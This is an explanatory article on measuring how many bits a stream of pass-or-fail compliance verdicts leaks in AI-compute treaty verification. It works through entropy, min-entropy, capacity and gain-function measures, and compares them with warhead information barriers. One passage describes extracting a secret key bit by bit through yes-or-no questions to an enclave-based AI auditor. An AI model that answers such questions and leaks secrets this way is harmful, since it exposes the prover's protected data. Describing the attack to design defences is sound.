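# Quantifying how many bits a stream of compliance verdicts leaks

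## What a compliance verdict is and what it can give away

A compliance verdict is the short answer, usually pass or fail, that checking equipment releases after examining secret data. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on such verdicts. One state, the prover, runs a data centre full of AI chips and does not want a rival state, the verifier, to see what is on them. The verifier wants evidence that the chips are doing only what the agreement allows. Secure equipment between them examines the prover's data and ideally gives the verifier only a verdict.

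The verifier can learn more from a verdict than whether the prover kept the rule. When a verdict is a fail, the verifier also learns the date of the failure. A pass that arrives hours late suggests that something delayed it. Each verdict may reveal little, but a treaty could produce verdicts every day for years. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can measure the total in bits.

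### Why states would want verdicts

Rival states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot check that others are limiting theirs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue this from the history of arms control, and add that the checking must not expose the prover's models, data or code, especially to theft. Fear of theft is reasonable because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a large file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

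One kind of rule caps the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. According to an estimate in its notes, 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) would need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, 1,600 of them would reach the 10^24 limit in about a week.

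Secure hardware is only one way to check such a rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Four of the eight include devices on or beside the chips that verify what the chips are doing, and these devices would produce the stream of verdicts.

### One check, from committed record to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a single check from start to finish. In the worst case it assumes, the prover and the verifier are both states, each colluding with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data.

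Recording for a compliance check starts long before anyone asks for the check. Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in the prover's data centre. The question and the reply pass over a link with a network tap, a simple device that captures traffic. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes if the data changes and from which nobody can feasibly recover the traffic. Both parties receive and store the hashes. The prover also keeps the underlying data and recomputes every hash to make sure the tap has sent out nothing else. The tap attaches no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each party records the arrival times itself.

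The result is a committed record that the verifier cannot read. If the prover later alters the data, it will no longer match the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tap. It uses an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, to let the prover see every bit that goes to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

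Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The challenge travels over a one-way link into the auditing environment, a small isolated computing facility inside the prover's data centre. Cankaya recommends at least three independent computers there: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The prover gives all three the original data behind the challenged hashes. Each computer confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns the chatbot's computation to see whether it gives the recorded reply. It then checks the result against the treaty, determining whether the computation was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the permitted list and whether the use was forbidden.

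The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The agreed verdict goes out through a relay that the prover controls. The relay converts the light signal to an electrical one and back, and can resend it in batches or at random times, which removes messages hidden in the light or the timing. Both parties get a copy. The verdict can be just a list of the challenged hashes if nothing is wrong. If there is suspicious data, the verdict can point to its hashes.

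A check can also end early. If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different reply, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves, and the verifier notices that it is missing. A check that nominally returns pass or fail therefore has more than two outcomes that the verifier can observe, and someone can also leak information by deliberately triggering a fault.

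No treaty uses a system like this, and nobody has built the whole of one. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither involves inspecting anyone's chips. Cankaya and colleagues had a design for the network tap and an estimate of the work involved, roughly a small team of engineers for a few months, but no demonstration device. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), data centre verification could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy, so a pause on training agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

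Other designs put the check elsewhere. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a dedicated processor, attached to the AI chip, that would make verifiable claims about what the chip has done. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers the verifier's questions with True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The hardware in these designs differs considerably, but each one outputs a short answer.

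### Intended disclosure and what comes with it

Under a treaty, the verifier is meant to learn only whether the prover kept the rule. For a cap on training runs, that is one yes or no for the whole year. Anything else the verifier can infer from the verdicts is an unintended disclosure, even if all the equipment worked as designed.

Suppose the verifier knows from a declaration that a cluster has 400 H100s, and a daily check reports whether any training run has passed 10^24 FLOP. At the speed in the draft treaty's notes, a run that uses the whole cluster crosses the cap after four weeks. If the first fail verdict comes on day 128, the verifier learns that the prover broke the rule, which is the purpose of the check. It can also count back four weeks and conclude that the run began around day 100. A single verdict at the end of the year would have revealed the violation but not the start date.

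People may not mind much if a verdict reveals a date about a prover that has broken a treaty, but compliant provers can leak information too, because checks make mistakes. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show its own cause, which could be attempted evasion, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or screening software misjudging an unusual case. If unusual cases are more common when the prover is doing something new, false alarms leak information about when that happens.

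Encryption does not stop verdicts from leaking information to the verifier. It keeps outsiders from reading data in storage or in transit, but the verifier is the intended recipient of the verdict and reads it in the clear.

Secure enclaves have the same limit. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps data and computation hidden even from the machine's operator. Rowstron's auditor is designed to run inside one, with a filter that blocks every output except the four permitted answers. Rowstron describes an easy attack in which the verifier asks "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?", then asks about the second bit, and continues until it has learned all L bits of the secret in L questions. This doesn't require breaking the enclave, and every answer is true and in the permitted format. Rowstron's defence is to limit the number of questions. Each answer is one of four, so it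 carries at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions can leak at most about 80 bits.

That attack needs a verifier who can choose the questions. A treaty could fix them in advance, which would block the most direct way to learn a key. Cankaya's system falls between free choice and fixed questions, since the verifier chooses which records to challenge and the auditing environment can run new screening programs as rules change. The paper mentions checking that both parties have signed a program before it runs. This would let the prover refuse a dangerous question, but only if the prover recognised it as dangerous.

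Zero-knowledge proofs are the most promising of the three, and also the easiest to misread. They let a prover convince the verifier that a computation on private data gave a stated result, without showing the data. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the auditing environment, which would be a real gain for the prover because no machine under the verifier's control would handle its secrets. But in Cankaya's formulation, the proof reveals nothing about the private data "beyond what x and y already imply", where x is the public input and y the public output. The verdict is part of y, so if a fail on day 128 implies a start around day 100, the proof does not hide that.

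Nuclear inspectors dealt with this problem earlier by using information barriers, equipment that measures a warhead but shows only a simple result. In both cases, the concern is what leaks from the prover to the verifier. Other papers study the opposite problem, in which a prover smuggles out the results of forbidden work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, for example, describes how to limit the unexplained information that can leave the prover's machines.

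### The 365-day example

In this example, a monitored cluster reports pass or fail once a day for 365 days on a single rule, a cap on the size of training runs. The prover wants to protect the day its largest run of the year began, a 256-bit signing key (a secret number its machines use to prove that messages are genuine), and its model's weights. The start day might reveal the schedule of a military project or a product launch.

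Each of these is a *secret* in the technical sense, a single value from a known set of possibilities. The start day has 365 possible values, and the key has 2^256.

The *prior* is the set of probabilities the verifier assigns to those values before it sees any verdicts. If the verifier has no evidence about the start day, it assigns each day of the year a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. If satellite images show that the cluster had no working cooling plant until the end of June, the verifier can rule out the first half of the year, which leaves 184 possible days.

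A *bit* is the amount of information that cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. The satellite images provided almost exactly one bit. If all of a secret's possible values are equally likely, the number of bits in it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. For 365 days that is 8.5, so nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions are always enough to find the day. A randomly chosen 256-bit key holds 256 bits. The weights of a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, take up 208 billion bits, though they may hold somewhat less information if they contain patterns.

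A *channel* is a table with the probability of each possible observation for each possible secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prover always complies but the check raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days and on 10% of days when a very large run begins, because the traffic looks unfamiliar. For the verdict on day 100, the channel has 365 rows, one per possible start day, and 364 of them are identical:

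| If the largest run began on | Pass on day 100 | Fail on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| day 100 | 90% | 10% |
| any other day | 99% | 1% |

A fail on day 100 is ten times as likely if the run began that day as if it began on another. Starting from the even prior, a verifier that sees a fail should raise its probability that the run began on day 100 from 0.27% to about 2.7%. A pass lowers that probability slightly, to 0.25%, so passes also leak information, but much less. If the check never made a mistake, a compliant prover would always pass, whatever the start day, and its verdicts would reveal nothing about when the run began.

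The *transcript* is everything the verifier observes over the accounting period, here a year: the 365 verdicts, their order, their arrival times and any gaps. For example, a transcript might have passes through day 99, a fail on day 100, no verdict on day 101 and a pass on day 102 that arrived forty minutes late. If the fail came in November instead, the transcript would be different even with the same number of passes and fails, and it could point to a different start day.

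The three secrets are exposed in different ways. The start day can leak without any tampering, because false alarms can depend on it. An honest check of a training cap has no reason to depend on the signing key, so every row in the key's channel should be the same, and a leak would require rigged equipment or a question like Rowstron's. With either of those, a year of pass-or-fail answers would be long enough to reveal all 256 bits of the key. A year is far too short to copy the weights, but one answer could still settle a single fact about them, such as whether the model has more than a trillion parameters. Cankaya warns that where the verifier's programmable machines work directly on weights and customer data, leaking even a single-digit number of bits can be consequential.

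## Measuring the leakage of a single verdict

Mutual information measures how much a verdict reduces the verifier's uncertainty about the secret on average, while min-entropy leakage measures how much it improves the verifier's chance of guessing the secret. The two can give very different numbers for the same verdict, and both depend on what the verifier believed beforehand. Negotiators who don't know what the other side believes can instead use the capacity of either measure, which is its largest value over all priors.

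### The four formulas

Here π(x) is the prior probability of secret x, and C(y|x) is the channel table's entry for the probability of observation y when the secret is x.

Mutual information starts from Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = Σ π(x) log2(1/π(x)), summed over all secrets x

Sixteen equally likely secrets have an entropy of 4 bits, and a secret that the verifier already knows has an entropy of 0. After an observation, the verifier updates its probabilities, and the new probabilities have an entropy of their own. H(X|Y) is the average of these remaining entropies, with each observation weighted by how often it occurs. Mutual information is the average fall:

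I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Min-entropy leakage starts from a guess. Before the verdict, the verifier does best by naming the most probable secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, called its chance of being right the *vulnerability* of the secret, V(X). After the verdict, the verifier names whichever secret has become most probable, and V(X|Y) is its overall chance of being right:

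V(X) = the largest π(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ over y of the largest π(x) C(y|x)

min-entropy leakage = log2( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

A verdict that doubles the chance of a correct guess leaks 1 bit by this measure, and one that quadruples it leaks 2.

Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior allows. It generally has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the worst prior. Min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior allows, is much easier:

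min-capacity = log2( Σ over y of the largest C(y|x) )

The maximum leakage over all priors is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel table, so calculating it does not require the prior. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009) proved this formula in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*. In any column, the largest π(x) C(y|x) cannot exceed the largest π(x) times the largest C(y|x). Adding up the columns and dividing by V(X), which is the largest π(x), leaves the sum of the column maxima as an upper limit. A uniform prior reaches this limit because all its π(x) are equal.

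The two capacities are equal for a deterministic check, meaning one whose verdict depends only on the secret. Every entry in its table is 0 or 1, and at least one secret produces each possible output, so the largest entry in each column is 1 and these maxima sum to the number of possible outputs. For Shannon capacity, the mutual information equals the entropy of the verdict because the check adds no randomness. That entropy is highest when all the outputs are equally likely, and some prior always makes them so. Both capacities are therefore log2 of the number of possible outputs, which is 1 bit for pass or fail and 2 bits for the four answers in Rowstron's prototype. Smith proved that the capacities agree but suspected that this was a coincidence, since the result does not extend to checks that involve chance.

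### A cap on run size, with 16 bands

Suppose the prover's largest run falls into one of 16 size bands, which the verifier considers equally likely. Only the top band exceeds the cap, and the check is always correct.

The verifier starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. One time in 16 the check fails, and the verifier learns the band exactly, gaining all 4 bits. The other 15 times it passes, which rules out one band and leaves log2 15 = 3.907 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.093 bits. The average gain is 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.093 = 0.337 bits, which is the mutual information.

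Before the verdict, the verifier's best guess has a 1 in 16 chance of naming the right band. After a fail it is certain to be right, and after a pass it has a 1 in 15 chance. Averaged over both verdicts, the chance is 1/16 × 1 + 15/16 × 1/15 = 2/16. The chance has doubled, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit.

The gap between 0.337 and 1 arises because the rare fail is weighted differently in the two measures. Mutual information is an average over verdicts, and the fail reveals a lot but has a weight of only 1/16. With 1,000 bands instead of 16, that weight would shrink to 1/1,000 and the mutual information would drop to 0.011 bits. The min-entropy leakage would still be 1 bit, because the verdict would still double the chance of a correct guess, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Smith gives the same result for a password checker, which leaks 1 bit when it accepts or rejects one particular password,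 however many passwords are possible.

Both capacities are also 1 bit, since the check is deterministic and has two outputs. The Shannon capacity is higher than the 0.337 bits leaked under the even prior because mutual information is greatest when both verdicts are equally likely. A verifier that gave the top band a probability of one half would therefore learn a full bit from the verdict. The even prior already maximizes min-entropy leakage, so the min-entropy capacity equals the leakage under that prior.

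If the cap were in the middle, so that the top eight bands failed, the mutual information would rise to 1 bit, because either verdict would halve the list of possible bands. The min-entropy leakage would stay at 1 bit, because the chance of a correct guess would still go from 1/16 to 1/8. Min-entropy leakage is therefore the same for a verdict that always halves the list and one that usually reveals almost nothing but occasionally reveals the exact band.

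The Shannon capacity and the min-capacity differ when verdicts are partly random. In the day 100 table from the 365-day example, where false alarms are partly random, the largest entry in the pass column is 99% and the largest in the fail column is 10%. These add up to 1.09, so the min-capacity is log2 1.09, or 0.124 bits, and the Shannon capacity is about a quarter of that. If all start days are equally likely, the verdict raises the verifier's chance of guessing the right one only from 0.274% to 0.299%.

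| Check | Mutual information (even prior) | Min-entropy leakage (even prior) | Shannon capacity | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bands, only the top one fails | 0.337 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 bands, the top eight fail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm on day 100 | 0.0006 | 0.124 | 0.033 | 0.124 |

None of these numbers separates intended from unintended disclosure. In the 16-band case, the verdict reveals only whether the prover broke the cap, which is what the verifier is supposed to learn, but it still counts as a bit. Smith saw the same problem with elections, where officials want to publish the tally and hide individual votes, and left it for future work.

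### Smith's case against mutual information

By 2009 most researchers who measured leakage used mutual information. Smith argued that a leakage measure should help estimate the danger to the secret, and that mutual information fails to do this when the danger is that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. He supported this with two programs, which are easy to apply to a randomly chosen 256-bit signing key.

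An all-or-nothing program treats the key as a number. If the number is divisible by 8, the program prints the whole key, and otherwise it prints 1. A partial-copy program always prints only the last 33 bits of the key.

The mutual information is 32.169 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 33 bits for the partial-copy program, so by this measure the partial copy leaks slightly more. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the partial copy always leaves 223 bits unknown, so a single guess at the key succeeds with probability 1 in 2^223. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, at about 253 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 33 bits for the partial copy.

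The figure of 32.169 bits is a correct average. One time in eight, the program reveals all 256 bits of the key, which contributes 32 bits to the average. The other seven times, it reveals only that the key is not divisible by 8, which is worth about 0.19 bits and contributes the remaining 0.169. This leaves an average of about 224 bits of uncertainty, and a theorem that Smith cites then implies that an attacker needs at least about 2^222 guesses on average. That bound is also correct, because seven times out of eight the attacker has learned almost nothing and has to search nearly the whole space. But people might wrongly infer from these averages that the key is safe, when the program reveals it completely one time in eight.

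A pass-or-fail compliance check can also reveal much more through one verdict than the other, even though no legitimate check would print a key. In the 16-band case, a fail reveals the exact band, while a pass reveals little.

Using Shannon capacity instead of mutual information doesn't fix the problem. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three secrets and three outputs, in which each secret has its own most likely output and produces it two times in three. In the first channel, the errors are split evenly between the other two outputs. In the second, all of a secret's errors go to the same wrong output. With an even prior, both channels raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, so both have a min-capacity of 1 bit, but their Shannon capacities are 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit. Braun and colleagues treat this as a defect of Shannon capacity, but the channels do differ,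 because every output of the second rules out one secret completely. That would be useful to a verifier with other sources of information, even if it does not help with the first guess.

Multiplying mutual information by a fixed number doesn't make it a safe measure of leakage either. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) proved in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that min-capacity is never smaller than mutual information and can be larger by any factor. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be yes or no, and a verdict matches it 51% of the time. The min-capacity is 0.029 bits and the mutual information is 0.0003 bits, about a hundred times less. As the accuracy approaches 50%, the ratio grows without limit.

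### What the Shannon measures are good for

Smith's argument is about an attacker with one guess. The lecture slides *Quantitative Information Leakage* describe an attacker who can ask whether the secret lies in any set it chooses, and who wants to find the secret in as few questions as possible. Shannon entropy is the natural measure for that attacker. A verifier with satellites, informants and power records is somewhat similar, since it might use each source to answer a yes-or-no question with some effort. Mutual information then estimates how many questions the verdict saves the verifier on average.

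Mutual information also obeys a chain rule, which makes it easy to account for a verdict with several parts:

I(X; Y1, Y2) = I(X; Y1) + I(X; Y2 | Y1)

The last term is the mutual information between the secret and the second part once the verifier knows the first, averaged over the possible values of the first. Suppose the 16-band verdict came with a flag showing whether the run was in the upper or lower eight bands. Pass or fail gives 0.34 bits and the flag adds 0.93 on average, for a total of 1.27.

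Min-entropy leakage doesn't add up like this. After a pass, the flag doubles the chance of a correct guess from 1/15 to 2/15, which is 1 bit. After a fail it adds nothing, since the verifier already knows the band. Averaging the two cases gives 0.94 bits, but the flag actually increases the leakage by 0.58 bits. Pass or fail alone leaks 1 bit, and the whole verdict, which has three possible outputs, leaks log2 3, or 1.58 bits.

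Shannon capacity is the highest long-run average number of bits per use that a sender can get through a noisy channel reliably. This is useful if someone has rigged a device to send out a key over many verdicts. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity underestimates leakage in other situations because it counts only messages that the receiver can reconstruct with almost no errors, whereas a guesser benefits from any improvement in its odds.

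Min-capacity is better for setting an upper limit on how much a single verdict can help an attacker, while Shannon measures are more useful for describing what usually happens.

### Gain functions for other kinds of attacker

A verifier might not need the exact secret. It might be content with a rough size, have several tries, or lose something by acting on a wrong guess. To cover these cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage*. An analyst lists the guesses or actions w that are open to the attacker and writes down a gain function g(w,x), the value to the attacker of choosing w when the secret is x. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, first without the observation and then with it:

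Vg(X) = the largest, over w, of Σ π(x) g(w,x)

Vg(X|Y) = Σ over y of the largest, over w, of Σ π(x) C(y|x) g(w,x)

g-leakage = log2( Vg(X|Y) / Vg(X) )

If the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage again. Other gain functions give other answers. For the 16-band check with only the top band failing:

| What the verifier wants | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | g-leakage in bits |
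|---|---|---|---|
| The exact band, in one guess | 1/16 | 2/16 | 1 |
| The exact band, in three guesses | 3/16 | 4/16 | 0.415 |
| Whether the run is in the upper or lower eight bands | 8/16 | 9/16 | 0.170 |
| The exact band, but errors are costly (1 if right, 0 if wrong, 1/2 for not guessing) | 1/2 | 17/32 | 0.087 |

In the last row, the verifier guesses only after a fail, when its guess is certain to be right.

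The choice of gain function can reverse the ranking of two programs by leakage. Smith's all-or-nothing program has almost the same min-entropy leakage as a program that always prints everything except the last three bits of the key. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) points out that an attacker with three guesses prefers the program that hides three bits, since three guesses cover three of the eight remaining possibilities. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the attacker prefers the all-or-nothing program, because it shows when a guess is safe.

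Another of Chatzikokolakis's examples has a database of 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and a program that reveals the password of one user chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the program leaks 10 bits out of 10,000. For an attacker who wants one particular user's password, it leaks about 1 bit out of 10. For an attacker who will accept any user's password, it leaks all 10 bits. A prover with many clusters could face this third kind of attacker if the verifier wanted to catch any one of the clusters at a sensitive moment.

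### One bound for every attacker

Min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function, a result that Alvim and colleagues called the Miracle Theorem. A treaty therefore doesn't need to list every gain function that a rival intelligence service might have, which would be impossible.

The proof is short. In the formula for Vg(X|Y), replace each C(y|x) with the largest entry in its column. With no negative gains, this can only increase the result. The column's largest entry no longer depends on x, so it moves outside the inner sum, and what remains inside is Vg(X), the gain before the observation. Adding up the columns gives

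Vg(X|Y) ≤ Vg(X) × Σ over y of the largest C(y|x)

The sum on the right is 2 raised to the min-capacity, so a channel with a min-capacity of b bits can multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 2^b. One clean pass-or-fail verdict can at most double it, regardless of the verifier's goals and prior beliefs. One of Rowstron's four-way answers can at most quadruple it, and the day 100 verdict can increase it by at most 9%. The theorem also holds when the attacker gets several guesses. An attacker with ten tries succeeds more often than one with a single try, but the verdict can still multiply its chances by at most the same factor.

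No smaller bound holds for all attackers, because an attacker who starts with a uniform prior and tries to guess the secret exactly already reaches this one. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum without the logarithm, called *Bayes capacity*, to compare privacy tools that scramble each user's data before collection.

Designers can sometimes compare two checks without choosing a measure of leakage. If they can produce check B's output from check A's without looking at the secret again, then B leaks no more than A to any attacker with any prior. For example, B might merge A's "error" into "fail", or report only pass or fail where A reports the exact band. Chatzikokolakis reports that the converse also holds, so if B never leaks more than A under any prior and gain function, then B's output can be produced by processing A's. For many pairs of checks, neither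 output can be produced from the other, and which check leaks more depends on the attacker.

### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues arrived at min-capacity differently, by assuming that the designer of a system doesn't know what the attacker is looking for. The attacker might want some other fact, U, that is only loosely related to the secret in the channel table. In their running example, an eavesdropper sees when packets cross a network and hopes to work out a password. The packet times reveal something about the timing of keystrokes, which makes some passwords more likely than others but doesn't determine the password.

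They defined *maximal leakage* as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can raise the chance of guessing U, over every possible U. There is no limit to the number of facts that an attacker might want, so this looks impossible to calculate. They proved that it equals

log2( Σ over y of the largest C(y|x) )

where the largest entry is taken over the secrets with a prior probability above zero. If the verifier has ruled out no secret completely, this is exactly the min-capacity. (Their paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

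This version fits a treaty well, because a prover might treat the size of its largest run as the secret, while the verifier mainly wants to know whether a weapons programme is under way, which would make large runs more likely. If the programme affects the verdict only through the size of the run, the same bound applies to guesses about the programme. If it affects the verdict in another way, perhaps by causing false alarms, the channel table has to include the programme as part of the secret.

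Issa and colleagues also showed that the figure stays the same if the attacker chooses its target after seeing the output, accepts an approximate answer or makes several guesses. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) proved that the two approaches still agree for a broader family of leakage measures.

### Where the numbers mislead

Capacity can greatly overstate what a verdict reveals in practice, because it assumes the worst-case prior. Suppose the verifier in the 16-band case thinks the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the top band and is equally likely to be in any of the other 15. The mutual information is then 0.011 bits and the min-entropy leakage is 0.02 bits, but both capacities are still 1 bit. A negotiator who limited verdicts by capacity would be guarding against a leak about fifty times larger than the expected one. This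 can still be justified, because the prover doesn't know the verifier's prior, and that prior may itself be wrong.

A low figure under a realistic prior can be misleading too. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people, in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. The min-entropy leakage is zero because the best guess is "no cancer" before the test and is still "no cancer" after a positive result. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%.

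The min-capacity of the test is log2 1.83, or about 0.87 bits. The paper shows that an attacker can gain all 0.87 bits under the same realistic prior if a correct guess of "cancer" is worth 124 times as much as a correct guess of "no cancer". Intelligence services are often in this position, since a covert project is improbable and discovering one is very valuable. Capacity may therefore overstate the leakage from a treaty verdict by less than the prior alone suggests.

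The bound is weak when the verifier already has a high chance of guessing correctly. If the verifier is 60% sure of something, a one-bit leak limits its chance of being right to 120%, which rules nothing out. For a 256-bit key, one bit raises the chance from 1 in 2^256 to at most 1 in 2^255, which is harmless. Issa and colleagues note that the bound is informative only when the starting chance is below 1 in 2^b. They also give a limit in percentage points: b bits can increase the chance of a correct guess by at most 1 − 2^(−b). For one bit that is 50 points, enough to settle a yes-or-no question that started at even odds, so limiting leakage to one bit may not protect a yes-or-no fact.

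All four measures average over the possible verdicts, so they can understate how much the worst one reveals. In the 16-band case, a fail multiplies the verifier's chance of naming the band by 16, even though the average factor is 2. Gonze and colleagues also use a max-case capacity, which depends on the single most revealing output. For a deterministic pass-or-fail check, this capacity is infinite, because a fail has a probability of zero under some secrets and one under others. Smith had already objected to a related worst-case measure because it gives a password checker the same bad score as a program that prints the password. Prover states may still want to examine the worst verdict separately, particularly if they expect to break the rule or face false alarms.

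These bounds concern the ratio between two chances, but sometimes the difference matters more. In an example from Alvim and colleagues (2014), a leak raises the chance of a correct guess from 2^−1000 to 2^−700. That is a factor of 2^300, but the attacker still has practically no chance. The difference is also more meaningful when wrong guesses carry a loss. Suppose the verifier gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for not guessing. Before the 16-band verdict, its best choice is not to guess, with an expected gain of 0. The verdict raises its expected gain to 1/16, which is a modest difference but an infinite ratio.

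If the prior and gain function are fixed, ratios and differences always rank two channels in the same order, since both increase with the gain after the observation. But their worst cases over all priors can rank the channels differently. A noisy report that names the correct band 25% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 15 at random, has a min-capacity of 2 bits, twice that of the pass-or-fail check. Yet it can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 18.75 percentage points, from 6.25% to 25%. The pass-or-fail check can raise it by 50 points if the verifier has already narrowed the possibilities to the top band and one other. A prover facing such a well-informed verifier would be safer with the noisy report.

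Ratios are easier to compute than differences. Anyone can check a min-capacity by adding up the largest entry in each column, but Alvim and colleagues (2014) proved that deciding whether the worst-case difference exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large table. This isn't a problem for one pass-or-fail verdict, whose table has only two columns, but a year's transcript has vastly more possible observations.

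## What warhead inspection research measured about valid or invalid signals

Nuclear weapons researchers have calculated how much information a treaty verdict could leak, but only in simulations. An inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. The researchers usually call the inspected state the host and the inspecting state the monitor, which correspond to the prover and the verifier.

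Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes rules that made states display some missiles openly to inspectors or satellites. Open display doesn't work for a warhead, because its design is secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) says that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party.

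### Information barriers

An information barrier may show only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains that the prover has to be sure the equipment releases nothing secret, while the verifier has to be sure the light reflects a genuine measurement, even though the prover may have had the equipment beforehand.

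Most work on information barriers has concentrated on keeping the raw measurement inside the box. But the light that shows the verdict depends on the object, so it can reveal something about the object even if the raw measurement never leaves the box. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues (2020) set out to measure this leakage at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They point out that a verdict reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent, which is hard to achieve when the secret and the property being checked belong to the same object.

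### A hidden isotope behind a valid or invalid signal

In the Sandia example, the prover presents a sealed container that should hold one treaty item. A legitimate item contains a known amount of caesium-137 and a second radioactive isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The verifier wants to know whether the item is legitimate, and the prover wants to hide which second isotope it contains. That secret has two possible values, so it holds at most 1 bit.

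A detector counts gamma rays in one energy band, from 579 to 735 keV. The researchers simulated six possible contents:

| Contents (activity in microcuries) | Legitimate? | Average counts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 5 |
| Caesium 7.263, cobalt 9.3 | Yes | 1,510 |
| Caesium 7.263, yttrium 10.0 | Yes | 1,450 |
| Caesium 7.263 only | No | 1,020 |
| Caesium 7.263, cobalt 14.7 | No | 1,750 |
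| Caesium 7.263, yttrium 12.8 | No | 1,700 |

Radioactive decay is random, so the count varies from one measurement to the next. For an average count of 1,480, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 38.

Reinhardt and colleagues compared two barriers. The single-range barrier shows "valid" if the count is within n√C of C, where C = 1,480 is the average of the two legitimate count rates and the range parameter n sets the width of the accepted range. The double-range barrier puts a separate range around each legitimate rate and accepts a count in either.

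Their metric uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log2( p(x)/q(x) )

Averaged over the verdicts, the divergence between the verifier's beliefs after and before each one equals the mutual information. The metric is the mutual information under the worst prior:

I* = the largest, over all priors f, of Σ p(y) D( p(Q|y) ‖ p(Q) )

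Here Q is the second isotope, y is the verdict and f is the prior, which assigns a probability to each of the six possible contents. This measure resembles Shannon capacity, except that the prior covers everything that might be in the container while only the isotope counts as secret. The researchers also calculated how much the verdict revealed about legitimacy under the prior for which it revealed the most about the isotope.

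With the single-range barrier and n near 3.75, the signal carried nearly 0.8 of the 1 bit that the prover wanted to hide. Below n = 1.0, it carried very little information about the isotope but a reasonable amount about legitimacy. With the double-range barrier, the signal carried a lot of information about legitimacy, more than 0.6 bits at some settings, but also a lot about the isotope at every setting. Reinhardt and colleagues concluded that a single range with n below 1.0 might be reasonable in this example, and warned that the result does not generalize.

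### Why the accepted range changes the leakage

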